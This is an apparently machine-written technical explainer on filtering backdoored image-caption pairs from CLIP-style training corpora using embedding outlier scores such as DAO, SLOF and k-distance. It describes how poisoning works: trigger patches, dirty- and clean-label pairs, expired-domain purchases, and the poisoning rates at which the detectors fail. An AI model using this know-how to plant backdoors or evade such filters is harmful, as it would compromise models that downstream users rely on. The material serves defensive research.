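# Filtering backdoored image-caption pairs by embedding outlier detection before contrastive pretraining

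## Backdoored image-caption pairs and where a filter can stop them

Contrastive language-image pretraining trains a model on images and their captions from the web, so nobody has to label the images by hand. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is the best-known model of this kind. The training sets contain from a few million to several billion image-caption pairs, far more than anyone can inspect. This lets an attacker add a small number of images that share a visual pattern, each with a caption the attacker chose. A model trained on them may learn to connect the pattern with the caption. Researchers call this learned link a backdoor and the pattern its trigger. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an image, and then it gives the output the attacker wanted.

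One defense is to find the attacker's pairs and delete them before training the model that will be deployed. Triggered images tend to sit in unusual places in a contrastive model's embedding space, and fairly old outlier detection methods can find many of them. How well this works depends heavily on which model supplies the embeddings and on the kind of attack.

### Two encoders and one loss

A contrastive model consists of an image encoder, which turns an image into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. These vectors are embeddings, and because both kinds live in one space, it makes sense to ask how close an image lies to a caption. Training works through the corpus in random batches. For a batch of $N$ pairs, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, write the loss as

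$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x,z_j^t)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x,z_k^t)/\tau)}\;-\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_k^x,z_k^t)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x,z_k^t)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_j^x$ is the embedding of image $j$, $z_j^t$ is the embedding of its caption, $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity measure such as cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is a scaling parameter learned during training. The first fraction compares image $j$'s similarity to its own caption with its similarity to all $N$ captions in the batch. If the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others, the fraction is near 1, its logarithm is near 0, and the term adds almost nothing to the loss. If other captions are closer, the loss is large. The second term makes the same comparison for each caption across the images. Minimizing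 the sum pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs in the batch apart.

This formula counts a caption as matching an image if the corpus pairs them, whether or not the caption is true. An attacker therefore only needs to get an image and a false caption paired in the corpus.

After training, a user can classify images without any further labeled data (zero-shot classification) by embedding one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and assigning each image to the sentence with the nearest embedding. Others train a small classifier on the image encoder's features. A backdoor can affect both uses because, as the review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out, it changes the geometry of the embedding space and not only a final decision boundary.

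### What a poisoned pair looks like

Take a photograph of a dog, 224 pixels on a side. Paste a 16×16 square of alternating black and white pixels into it, which covers about half a percent of the picture, and give it the caption "a photo of a banana". That is a poisoned pair. In symbols, the attacker replaces image $x$ with

$$x' = m\odot\Delta + (1-m)\odot x$$

where $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask $m$ sets how much of the trigger shows at each pixel. For the square patch, $m$ is 1 inside the square and 0 outside it. A small constant $m$ over the whole picture gives a faint overlay instead.

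The attacker repeats this with a few hundred different photographs. The pairs share only the patch and the word "banana", so training can easily reduce the loss on them by connecting the two. Later the attacker can put the patch on any picture and expect the model to classify it as a banana. Huang and colleagues used "banana" as the target in most of their experiments because it is a category in ImageNet, the standard image-classification benchmark, and appears often in web captions.

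The dog captioned as a banana is a dirty-label attack because the caption is false, which a person looking at the pair would notice. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the patch only on images whose captions already mention bananas, so every caption stays true. The attacker needs more pairs for this. With the same type of image encoder, Huang and colleagues got a 100% success rate with dirty-label patches in 0.01% of the corpus, and 95% with clean-label patches in 0.07%.

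Targeted poisoning uses no trigger. The attacker chooses one image, such as a portrait of a particular person, and inserts copies of it with many different captions that name the target class. The trained model then misclassifies that image and, if the attack works as intended, no others.

### How few pairs it takes

Carlini and Terzis (2021) first demonstrated a backdoor attack on image-text models in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They trained an open-source version of CLIP on Conceptual Captions, a set of about 3 million captioned web images, after adding pairs whose images had a checkerboard patch in the upper left corner. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the corpus, the backdoor worked on zero-shot classification 50% of the time. Targeted poisoning, which makes a model assign one chosen image to a chosen ImageNet category, needed only three poisoned pairs to succeed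 in 40% of the 32 models they trained. None of the poisoned models had a statistically significant loss of accuracy on clean images, so an ordinary benchmark run would not have revealed the poisoning.

Earlier attacks targeted supervised classifiers, which learn from a fixed list of labels, and needed much more poisoned data. Carlini and Terzis report that clean-label attacks poison 1% of the training data on average, and Huang and colleagues give a range of 1% to 10% for supervised attacks generally. One percent of the 400 million pairs used to train the original CLIP would be 4 million pairs.

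The attack has a complication that supervised attacks lack. Training can reduce the loss on a poisoned pair by moving the image's embedding towards the caption's, which is what the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's, which doesn't help him. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions, collected by searching the corpus for every caption that contained the target word, because shifting one visual feature is easier than shifting the embeddings of all those captions.

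Two of their follow-up experiments bear on filtering. In the first, they held the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the corpus from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. The attack worked about equally well at every size, although with only 75 poisoned pairs it weakened once the corpus passed a million. An attacker may therefore not need proportionally more poison for a larger corpus, but the backdoor experiments stopped at 3 million pairs, and whether the pattern continues beyond that is a guess. In the second, they measured how similar a backdoored model's embeddings of two unrelated images are when both images carry the patch. The average similarity was 0.78, against roughly 0.1 for ordinary pairs of images. Triggered images therefore cluster together in embedding space, and outlier scores can detect the unusual neighborhood they form.

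Ordinary data cleaning does little to stop these attacks. Corpus builders remove exact duplicates, for instance, but Carlini and Terzis note that an attacker can evade this by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the image or a few irrelevant words to the caption, without weakening the attack.

### Getting poison into a list of links

Three public datasets recur in this research. Google researchers built Conceptual Captions (CC3M) from web images and their alt-text, the short description a web page gives for an image. Its 3,318,333 training pairs passed strict filters for grammar and for whether the words fit the picture. In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) loosened several of those filters to obtain CC12M, which has 12,423,374 pairs but noisier captions. Human raters judged 76.6% of a small sample a good fit, against 90.3% reported for CC3M. *RedCaps* (Desai,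 Kaul and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of about 12 million pairs from 350 topic forums on Reddit, with captions that users wrote for their own posts.

All three come as lists that pair each caption with a web address, and users download the images from their current hosts. Some links no longer work, which is why Huang and colleagues could obtain only 2.3 million of the CC3M pairs.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can exploit this arrangement by buying expired domains. The new owner controls every image that the list still points to on that domain and can serve different images to anyone who downloads the dataset later. The researchers counted the images on expired domains that were for sale and priced those domains using Google Domains listings from July 2023. Controlling at least 0.01% of each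 dataset they priced would have cost less than $60 a year. (Huang and colleagues cite the same paper for a price of $10, which does not match its figure.) For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.08% of CC3M, or about 2,600 images, nearly nine times the 300 that Carlini and Terzis needed.

An attacker who buys a domain cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the list, but can look for domains whose images already have captions about bananas. The attacker can then stamp the patch on the existing photographs, which gives clean-label pairs, or replace them with patched photographs of something else, which gives pairs with false captions. To test whether poisoning works under this restriction, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a corpus of about 400 million pairs, and trained a model on it. The attack changed the classification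 of a targeted image 60% of the time, at a poisoning rate of 0.00025%. This was targeted poisoning, and they did not repeat the experiment with a trigger.

RedCaps images all sit on three hosts (Reddit, Imgur and Flickr), so an attacker would gain nothing by buying small lapsed domains. But anyone can post to Reddit, and an attacker who does so also writes the caption. The post would need at least two upvotes and would have to survive moderation for at least six months, because Desai and colleagues collected no posts newer than that.

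Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M and LAION-400M for evidence of real attacks by looking for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed. They found one in CC3M, where a domain squatter was serving advertisements, and none in LAION-400M that looked malicious. Researchers have shown that the attack is possible, but there is no known case of it.

They also proposed a remedy, which six of the datasets have adopted. The maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if a single byte does, and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match. This check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize and re-encode them. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Hashes also can't help if an image was poisoned from the start, because a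 match only shows that the downloader received what the maintainer saw. A filter that examines the content can catch such images.

### What the defender knows, and the order of work

In the usual threat model, which Huang and colleagues adopt, the attacker can insert or alter pairs but has no access to the training process. The defender fully controls training but does not know the trigger, the target, the poisoning rate, or which pairs are bad. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes a harder setting, in which the defender does not know whether any pairs are poisoned and the attacker knows the model's architecture and every published defense.

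Given those assumptions, filtering goes in this order:

1. Download the images and keep that exact copy, since a link may serve a different image next time.
2. Embed every image and caption with a scoring encoder, which need not be the model that the defender finally trains.
3. Score each pair by how odd its surroundings in the embedding space are.
4. Cut the pairs with the highest scores.
5. Train the final model from scratch on what remains.
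6. Check that the model still performs well on clean images and, where the trigger is known, that the trigger no longer works.

For the second step, Huang and colleagues take embeddings from a CLIP model already trained on the suspect corpus, including its poisoned pairs, so the defender has to train twice and discard the first model. Li and colleagues use public pretrained encoders and do no training before filtering. The best published results for outlier scores come from the method that requires training twice.

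A defender could also intervene later. Some methods change how training treats the pairs, others repair a trained model by fine-tuning it, and others screen incoming images once the model is in use. A practical advantage of filtering is that the cleaned corpus can be used to train any number of models. Filtering can also be combined with these later methods.

### Measuring a filter

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 pairs, of which 100 are poisoned, and a filter flags 95 of the poisoned pairs along with 10,000 clean ones. Its recall, the share of poisoned pairs it flags, is 95%. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean pairs it flags, is 1%. Researchers often report the FPR at the cutoff where recall is exactly 95%, written FPR@95, which is also 1% here. Although these rates are good, more than 99% of the flagged pairs are clean, because poisoned pairs are so rare in the corpus.

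The area under the ROC curve (AUC) needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. Even at an AUC of 99.8%, the average poisoned pair in this corpus has about 2,000 clean pairs ranked above it, which the defender has to discard to reach it.

The attack success rate (ASR) measures the trained model, not the filter. If researchers add the patch to 1,000 test photographs that contain no bananas and the model classifies 40 of them as bananas, the ASR is 4%. High recall does not guarantee a low ASR. The filter above leaves five poisoned pairs in the corpus, and Carlini and Terzis managed targeted poisoning with three. Researchers can compute all of these figures because they planted the poison themselves, but a defender with a real corpus has no list of poisoned pairs and usually doesn't know which trigger to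 test.

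## How local-outlier scores single out triggered images

Carlini and Terzis found that triggered images lie close together in a backdoored model's embedding space. They form a tight group within the full corpus, but Huang and colleagues detect them by their sparse surroundings in a random batch of 2,048 pairs. A batch that small rarely contains more than one triggered image, so a triggered image usually has few close neighbors there.

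At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the 2.3-million-pair copy of CC3M contains about 230 poisoned pairs, so each triggered image shares its patch with about 229 others. A batch of 2,048 pairs contains 0.2 triggered images on average. A triggered image in a batch has an 81% chance of being the only one there, and less than a 2% chance of appearing with two or more others. Without other triggered images, which would have been its nearest neighbors, the nearest points are ordinary pictures. These are fairly far away because the patch has moved the image's embedding away from other photographs of dogs.

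The scores below measure "some way off" in different ways. All are general data-mining tools, and most are older than CLIP.

### Distance to the k-th neighbor

The simplest score is $k\text{-dist}(q)$, the distance from an embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor in the reference sample. With $k=16$, this is the radius of the smallest ball around $q$ that contains 16 other embeddings, so a large value means that $q$ has few embeddings near it.

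The k-distance doesn't account for what is normal for a given kind of picture. Suppose the beach photographs in a corpus closely resemble one another and the scans of old maps do not. Most maps will then have larger k-distances than most beach photographs, so a filter that removes the images with the largest values will throw out many harmless maps.

### LOF and its simpler version

The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues proposed in 2000, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbors. An image of a map, for example, gets an ordinary score if its neighbors are other maps in equally sparse regions.

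LOF takes three steps, which Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, restate before building on them. The first defines a "reachability distance" between a point $p$ and its neighbor $s$:

$$\mathrm{reach}_k(p\leftarrow s)=\max\{k\text{-dist}(s),\ d(p,s)\}$$

This is the ordinary distance $d(p,s)$ unless $p$ is very close to $s$, in which case the k-distance of $s$ takes its place. The substitution keeps a few tiny distances from producing enormous densities. The next step averages these distances over the $k$ nearest neighbors of $p$, a set written $\mathrm{NN}_k(p)$, and inverts the average to get a density:

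$$\mathrm{lrd}_k(p)=\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s\in \mathrm{NN}_k(p)}\mathrm{reach}_k(p\leftarrow s)\right)^{-1}$$

Finally, LOF is the average ratio of the neighbors' densities to the point's own:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(q)}$$

A value near 1 means that the area around $q$ is about as dense as the areas around its neighbors. Larger values mean that $q$ is more isolated than its neighbors.

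Each density depends on the k-distances of several other points, so LOF has to search for neighbors of neighbors of neighbors. In 2014 Schubert and colleagues described a simplified version, SLOF, which uses the inverse of the k-distance as the density and saves one level of searching:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

If an image has to reach twice as far for its sixteenth neighbor as each of its neighbors does, its SLOF is 2.

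### Why the number of dimensions matters

A ratio of two radii is not quite a ratio of two densities. On a flat sheet with evenly scattered points, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. In a solid, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number by eight. In general, for radii $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the corresponding volumes $V_1$ and $V_2$,

$$\frac{V_2}{V_1}=\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^{m}\quad\text{so that}\quad m=\frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

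where $m$ is the dimension. The second form is useful because it recovers the dimension from how fast the contents of a ball grow, and data can supply that growth rate.

Houle turned this idea into a formal quantity in 2017, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn data point falls within distance $r$ of the point of interest, and let $F'(r)$ be its rate of change. Then

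$$\mathrm{LID}=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

An embedding may have hundreds of coordinates while the images near it differ in only a few independent ways. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many. The estimate need not be a whole number, and it varies between regions of the same dataset.

Huang and colleagues estimate it by maximum likelihood from the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbors:

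$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(q)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\ln\frac{d(q,o)}{k\text{-dist}(q)}\right)^{-1}$$

Each term compares one neighbor's distance with that of the farthest neighbor in the set. If all the neighbors lie at nearly the same distance, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large. This is typical of an isolated point, which has no close neighbors but many at about the same distance farther out. LID can therefore serve as an outlier score by itself, and it is one of the detectors in these experiments.

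### DAO

Anderberg and colleagues used LID to correct SLOF. Their score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), is

$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(o)}$$

The exponent follows from counting points. The ball of radius $k\text{-dist}(q)$ around $q$ and the ball of radius $k\text{-dist}(o)$ around a neighbor $o$ each contain $k$ points. Enlarging the ball around $o$ to radius $k\text{-dist}(q)$ multiplies its count by the ratio of the radii raised to the local dimension at $o$. This factor is the ratio of the number of points around $o$ to the number around $q$ at equal radius, and DAO averages it over the neighbors. The published proof shows that the relation is exact in the limit as the radii shrink to zero, but it is an approximation with real data and $k=16$.

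SLOF is DAO with every exponent set to 1, which amounts to assuming that the data are one-dimensional everywhere. Anderberg and colleagues call this assumption theoretically unjustified. How much it harms detection in practice depends on how much the dimension varies. They generated 480 artificial datasets, each with two clusters of 800 points in a 32-dimensional space. One cluster always had an intrinsic dimension of 8, while the other's ranged from 2 to 32. When both had dimension 8, DAO, SLOF, LOF and plain k-distance did equally well. As the difference in dimension grew, DAO showed no apparent loss and the others got worse. K-distance lost the most, almost one percentage point of AUC for each dimension of difference, because it tends to pick out points from whichever region has the higher dimension.

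They also compared the methods on 393 real datasets, and DAO tended to outperform the other methods by more on datasets where LID varied more. The correlation between that variation and DAO's lead over SLOF was modest, at 0.34. The largest dataset had about 515,000 points, and outliers made up at least 1% of each dataset, a hundred times the share of poison in a typical attack on CLIP. For each method, they reported results for the value of $k$ between 5 and 100 that gave the best AUC, but a defender cannot choose $k$ that way without knowing which pairs are poisoned. This work gives good reasons to prefer DAO in general, but the evidence for using it on image-caption pairs comes from the experiments with poisoned CLIP models.

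DAO's performance also depends on the LID estimator. It was consistently strong on the artificial data with the maximum-likelihood estimator, but fell behind SLOF and LOF in some cases with an estimator that uses a neural network to estimate density. The maximum-likelihood estimator also adds little computation, because it reuses distances from the neighbor search.

### Isolation forest

Isolation forest, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, separates points with random splits instead of measuring the distances between them. It builds many trees, each from a small random subsample. Each tree splits its subsample at a random value of a randomly chosen coordinate, then splits each part the same way until every point is alone. A point far from the rest is isolated after few splits. If $\bar h$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate a point and $c$ is the average expected for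 a subsample of that size, the score is $2^{-\bar h/c}$, and values near 1 mark outliers. The method is fast, but like k-distance, it handles naturally sparse regions poorly because it doesn't compare a point with its own neighbors. On poisoned CLIP data, k-distance and isolation forest can still both outperform detectors designed for backdoors in supervised classifiers.

### A worked example

Take $k=2$, so that the arithmetic fits on a line. A triggered image is the only one of its kind in the reference sample. Its nearest neighbors are two clean pictures at distances 0.7 and 0.8, so its k-distance is 0.8. The k-distances of these neighbors are 0.4 and 0.5. Then

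$$\mathrm{SLOF}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.8}{0.4}+\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)=\frac{2+1.6}{2}=1.8$$

If the two neighbors have LIDs of 3 and 4,

$$\mathrm{DAO}=\frac{1}{2}\left(2^3+1.6^4\right)=\frac{8+6.55}{2}\approx 7.3$$

A ball of radius 0.8 around one of these neighbors would contain roughly seven times as many pictures as the same ball around the triggered image. The exponent turns a ratio of about 2 into one of about 7. A clean picture whose k-distance equals those of its neighbors would score 1 on both measures, so DAO separates the triggered image from such a picture much more widely.

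If the sample also contains a second triggered image, 0.05 away from the first, that image becomes the first one's nearest neighbor, and the clean picture at 0.7 becomes the second nearest. The second triggered image is almost the same distance from the clean pictures as the first, so its k-distance is also about 0.7 and it contributes a ratio of 1. The clean neighbor still contributes 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. The first image's SLOF score falls to about 1.4 and its DAO score to about 3.2.

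If a third triggered image is also 0.05 from each of the other two, each triggered image's two nearest neighbors are the other triggered images. All three then have a k-distance of 0.05, so every ratio is 1 and stays 1 when raised to any power.

| Triggered companions in the sample | k-distance | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

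By the last row, the triggered image's SLOF and DAO scores look normal. Its k-distance is lower than the clean images' values of 0.4 and 0.5, so it looks less suspicious than they do on that measure.

LID fails sooner, because one close neighbor among distant ones is enough to turn a very high estimate into a very low one. When the triggered image is alone, its two neighbors are at nearly equal distances, 0.7 and 0.8, and the estimate is about 15. Adding a second triggered image changes the distances to 0.05 and 0.7, and the estimate drops to about 0.76.

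The general rule is easy to read off for SLOF and DAO. Suppose that $c$ of an image's $k$ neighbors are companions with the same trigger and that the clean ones contribute an average value $R$. The companions contribute about 1 each, so the score is roughly

$$1+\left(1-\frac{c}{k}\right)(R-1)$$

With $k=16$ and $R=7.3$, one companion lowers DAO from 7.3 to 6.9, eight lower it to about 4.2, and sixteen lower it to 1. A filter with $k=16$ can therefore still work with a few companions in the batch, but it fails when they fill the whole neighborhood.

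### Scoring a corpus batch by batch

Huang and colleagues apply the scores in the following way:

1. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs from the corpus.
2. Embed all the images and captions with the scoring encoder.
3. Take each image embedding in turn as the query. The reference sample consists of the other image embeddings in the batch and the caption embeddings.
4. Find the query's 16 nearest neighbors in the reference sample and its k-distance.
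5. Find the k-distance of each neighbor and, for DAO, its LID.
6. Compute the score, and continue with new batches until every pair in the corpus has one.

A higher score means the pair is more likely to be poisoned. Scoring each pair requires computing at most 4,096 distances, so scoring all 2.3 million pairs requires at most about 9.4 billion. Comparing every image with every other embedding in the corpus would require over 500 times as many.

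The documentation for their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, differs from this procedure. Its example passes a batch of images without captions to the DAO detector and describes the reference sample as all the other samples in the batch. The example may give somewhat different scores from the written procedure, so a defender should use one version throughout.

The example also uses a slower but more precise method of computing Euclidean distances. When two vectors are close, the fast method subtracts nearly equal numbers, which can make the computed distance very inaccurate. This would matter most for near-duplicates, where the k-distance in the denominator of SLOF and DAO is tiny.

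For runs on several GPUs, another setting lets the code pool embeddings from all of them. If four GPUs each hold 2,048 pairs, pooling makes the reference sample four times larger, with four times as many triggered images, so the relevant sample size is the pooled one.

Because batches are random, one triggered image may share its batch with several others while another has none. A defender can reduce this variation by scoring each pair in several different batches and averaging the scores. Since the scores measure isolation, they can also be high for a clean picture of a rare subject, which is likely to be the only one of its kind in its batch.

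### When the poison fills the neighborhood

The expected number of triggered images in a batch is the poisoning rate times the batch size. If triggered images are closer to one another than to anything else, we can also work out how many of a triggered image's neighbors should be clean. The calculation below ignores the captions in the reference sample.

| Poisoning rate | Triggered images in a batch of 2,048 | Clean neighbors with $k=16$ | Clean neighbors with $k=256$ |
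|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | nearly 16 | nearly 256 |
| 1% | 20 | usually 0 | 236 |
| 5% | 102 | 0 | 154 |
| 10% | 205 | 0 | 51 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the number of triggered images in a batch is not a problem. At 1% it is, because a triggered image shares its batch with 20 others on average, and the score uses only 16 neighbors. Since the number varies between batches, about one triggered image in eight would still have a clean neighbor, but the rest would have only triggered neighbors.

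Huang and colleagues tested the scores at higher poisoning rates, and their results partly fit this count. With the usual $k=16$, DAO's AUC falls to 64.88% at a poisoning rate of 10%, not far above chance. With $k=256$ it recovers to 99.98%. The table explains the recovery, because at 10% a batch contains about 205 triggered images, and a neighborhood of 256 can hold all of them plus about 51 clean images. The clean images are then a fifth of the terms in the average. If they contributed 7.3 each, as in the worked example, the triggered image would score about 2.3, against about 1 for an ordinary image.

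As the small example suggests, LID's AUC drops below 50% at poisoning rates of 1% and above, so triggered images tend to score lower than clean ones. A defender who removed the pairs with the highest LID scores at such a rate would mostly delete clean pairs and keep the poisoned ones. Reversing the ranking would help, but the defender would need to know already that the poisoning rate was high.

At 10% poisoning, a batch contains about 205 poisoned captions in addition to the 205 triggered images. If those captions lay as close to a triggered image as the other triggered images do, it would have about 410 poisoned points around it, and all 256 of its nearest neighbors would be poisoned. DAO could then hardly recover to 99.98% at $k=256$. So either the captions lie farther away than the images, or the experiment used only images as references, as the example in the code does. The published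 numbers are not enough to tell which.

### Why k-distance held up

K-distance's AUC of 100% at poisoning rates of 1% and 5% does not fit this explanation. At those rates, by the count, a triggered image has few clean neighbors or none, which is the situation in which k-distance fell from 0.8 to 0.05 in the worked example.

The code's documentation, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces it, doesn't explain the result, but it describes an option to supply a separate reference set in place of the batch. Using a poison-free set would not explain why k-distance kept working and LID did not. A triggered image would have no other triggered images among the references at any poisoning rate, so both scores, run on the same references, would have kept working.

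A more likely explanation is that the triggered images are less tightly packed than the example assumes, though nobody appears to have tested this. The example's spacing of 0.05 was chosen for easy arithmetic. Carlini and Terzis measured an average similarity of 0.78 between triggered images, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.66 between vectors of length 1, compared with about 1.34 for ordinary pairs of images. Triggered images are therefore much closer together than randomly chosen images, but they may not be closer together than a clean image is to its sixteenth nearest neighbor, which is the relevant comparison for k-distance.

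SLOF and DAO score such a loose group as normal once all 16 of each member's neighbors are companions. They compare each member's spacing with that of its neighbors, and because the spacing is the same throughout the group, the ratios are close to 1 whether the members lie 0.05 or 0.66 apart. K-distance keeps the absolute spacing, so it can still separate a loose group of triggered images from denser groups of clean ones, although the same property makes it unfair to old maps.

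Training itself may loosen the group of triggered images as the poisoning rate rises. When a batch contains twenty patched photographs with twenty banana captions, the contrastive loss pushes each photograph away from the other nineteen captions, so the encoder has to preserve some differences between the photographs to tell them apart. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, this effect is weak or absent because a batch rarely contains two poisoned pairs.

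This account can produce an AUC of 100% only if practically every triggered image is farther from its sixteenth-nearest neighbor than any clean image is from its own. That is a demanding condition, and measuring these distances in a model trained at 1% or 5% poisoning would show whether it holds. Until someone does this, a defender should not rely on k-distance to catch heavy poisoning with every trigger and encoder. Computing it alongside DAO takes almost no extra work, since DAO already needs the k-distances.

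### Choosing k and the size of the reference sample

The defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, so the rule is most useful as an upper limit on that rate. SLOF and DAO should work as long as the expected number of triggered images in the reference sample stays well below $k$. With 2,048 pairs and $k=16$, the expected number reaches $k$ at a poisoning rate of 16/2,048, or about 0.78%. In the 2.3-million-pair copy of CC3M, that is about 18,000 poisoned pairs. An attacker could try to hide by planting that many, but it would take nearly eighty times as many as the attacks at 0.01% use.

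Raising $k$ extends the limit but makes the comparison less local. A neighborhood of 256 is an eighth of the batch size, and a clean picture may have little in common with its 256 nearest neighbors. A defender can instead score the corpus with $k=16$, $64$ and $256$ and examine the images whose scores rise sharply as $k$ grows. A group of twenty to two hundred triggered images in each batch should show this pattern, because a larger neighborhood extends past the group into the empty space around it.

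For corpora with a high poisoning rate, the documentation that Ecosyste.ms reproduces suggests using a small clean subset as the reference sample. The sample then contains no other triggered images, so the method works at any poisoning rate, provided that the subset resembles the corpus. If the subset contains no maps, for example, every map in the corpus will look isolated. Someone also has to verify that the subset is clean, which for web data is a large part of the original problem.

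The same documentation says that larger batches are better. A larger sample gives a more accurate estimate of the density around each clean image and leaves fewer unusual but harmless images isolated. But the advice has a limit, because at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a reference sample of 160,000 pairs would contain 16 triggered images, about as many as the standard neighborhood can hold.

The formulas for SLOF and DAO imply that searching the entire corpus for neighbors would be a mistake, though this is an inference and not a reported experimental result. In a full search, the scores depend on the total number of poisoned pairs rather than their rate. Once an attacker has planted 17 images that lie closer to one another than to anything else, each has 16 close neighbors, and SLOF and DAO with $k=16$ come out near 1 however large the corpus is. These scores would therefore miss the 300 pairs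 that Carlini and Terzis used in a search of all of CC3M, although they can find such images in a batch of 2,048. Because these detectors rely on a small random reference sample, a defender shouldn't replace it with a full search when more computing power is available.

### Looking for tight clusters instead

Unlike a small batch, a full search directly shows the triggered images as a group. Detecting that group requires a score that rises when an image has too many close neighbors.

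Checking the lowest SLOF or DAO scores as well as the highest would still miss nearly all of a group of 230 triggered images. Anderberg and colleagues note that a density ratio below 1 is also abnormal, because it means data are unusually concentrated at one point, but their method looks only for ratios above 1. A point has a ratio below 1 only if its surroundings are denser than those of its neighbors. Inside the triggered group, a point's neighbors have surroundings as dense as its own, so nearly all the members would score about 1 and fall in the middle of the ranking.

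Counting works better. For each image, the defender counts how many others in the corpus lie within a small fixed distance $\varepsilon$:

$$n_\varepsilon(q)=\#\{o\neq q:\ d(q,o)\le\varepsilon\}$$

In a tight enough cluster of 230 triggered images, each image would have a neighbor count near 229. Programs that remove near-duplicates from web data already run this kind of neighbor search, and a defender could save their counts.

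DBSCAN, a standard clustering method, turns such counts into groups. It takes a distance $\varepsilon$ and a minimum number of points. Any point with at least that many others within $\varepsilon$ is a core point. Core points within $\varepsilon$ of each other belong to the same cluster, other points join if they lie within $\varepsilon$ of a core point, and the rest are labeled noise. The defender doesn't have to specify the number of clusters, which is useful when the number of attacks is unknown. The defender can then sort the clusters by size and tightness and inspect them.

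Researchers have used clustering to detect backdoors in supervised classifiers. The defender can take the images of one labeled class at a time and check whether their internal representations split into a clean group and a poisoned one. Early versions used k-means, which divides data into a fixed number of groups, and they raised many false alarms or worked only within a certain range of poisoning rates. Later versions used Gaussian mixtures or DBSCAN. Image-caption data has no labeled classes, so the defender has to search the whole corpus, where a few hundred triggered images form one cluster among very many.

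Most of those clusters will be harmless, because web corpora are full of logos, product photographs and pictures that hundreds of sites have copied. Copies of a logo look alike, unlike the photographs under a backdoor patch, so a defender could compare the clusters with the results of a pixel-based duplicate search. A cluster is worth inspecting if its images are neighbors in the embedding space but not near-duplicates in their pixels, especially if the captions share an unexpected word. This test will also flag many harmless clusters, such as different photographs of the same landmark, but someone can check a cluster by opening a handful of its images.

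Choosing $\varepsilon$ is hard. If triggered images lie about 0.66 apart, as the similarity that Carlini and Terzis measured implies, a search at 0.05 will find exact copies but miss the triggered images. A search at 0.66 may catch them, but because DBSCAN links clusters through chains of intermediate points, it could also merge large parts of the ordinary corpus into one cluster that includes the triggered images.

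## Choosing the encoder that supplies the embeddings

These distances depend on the encoder that produced the embeddings. A patched photograph of a dog can lie far from its neighbors in one encoder's space and among ordinary dog photographs in another's. A defender can train an encoder on the suspect corpus or download a pretrained one, and published results differ greatly between the two choices.

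### Training on the suspect corpus first

Huang and colleagues take their scoring encoder from a first training run on the unfiltered corpus, so "before pretraining" means before the second and final run. The code's documentation, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces it, gives separate commands to train the model, score the pairs, and compute the AUC, in that order. Its usage example describes the model as a CLIP encoder "trained on these images".

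Training the first model on 2.3 million pairs took about 100 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. Scoring took another 15 minutes on four A100s, or one GPU-hour, so training accounts for about 99% of the filter's compute. If the final model has the same size and training schedule as the first, filtering roughly doubles the total compute.

A team that has already trained a model on the corpus, perhaps as a pilot run, can use it to score the pairs and needs no compute for further training. Training the first model on a small sample of the corpus also saves compute, but it is riskier. A tenth of CC3M would contain only about 30 of the 300 poisoned pairs that Carlini and Terzis planted. A model trained on that sample might never learn the trigger, and the poisoned pairs would then not stand out as outliers. Using a smaller network or making fewer passes over the whole corpus seems safer, though it is unclear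 how little training is enough.

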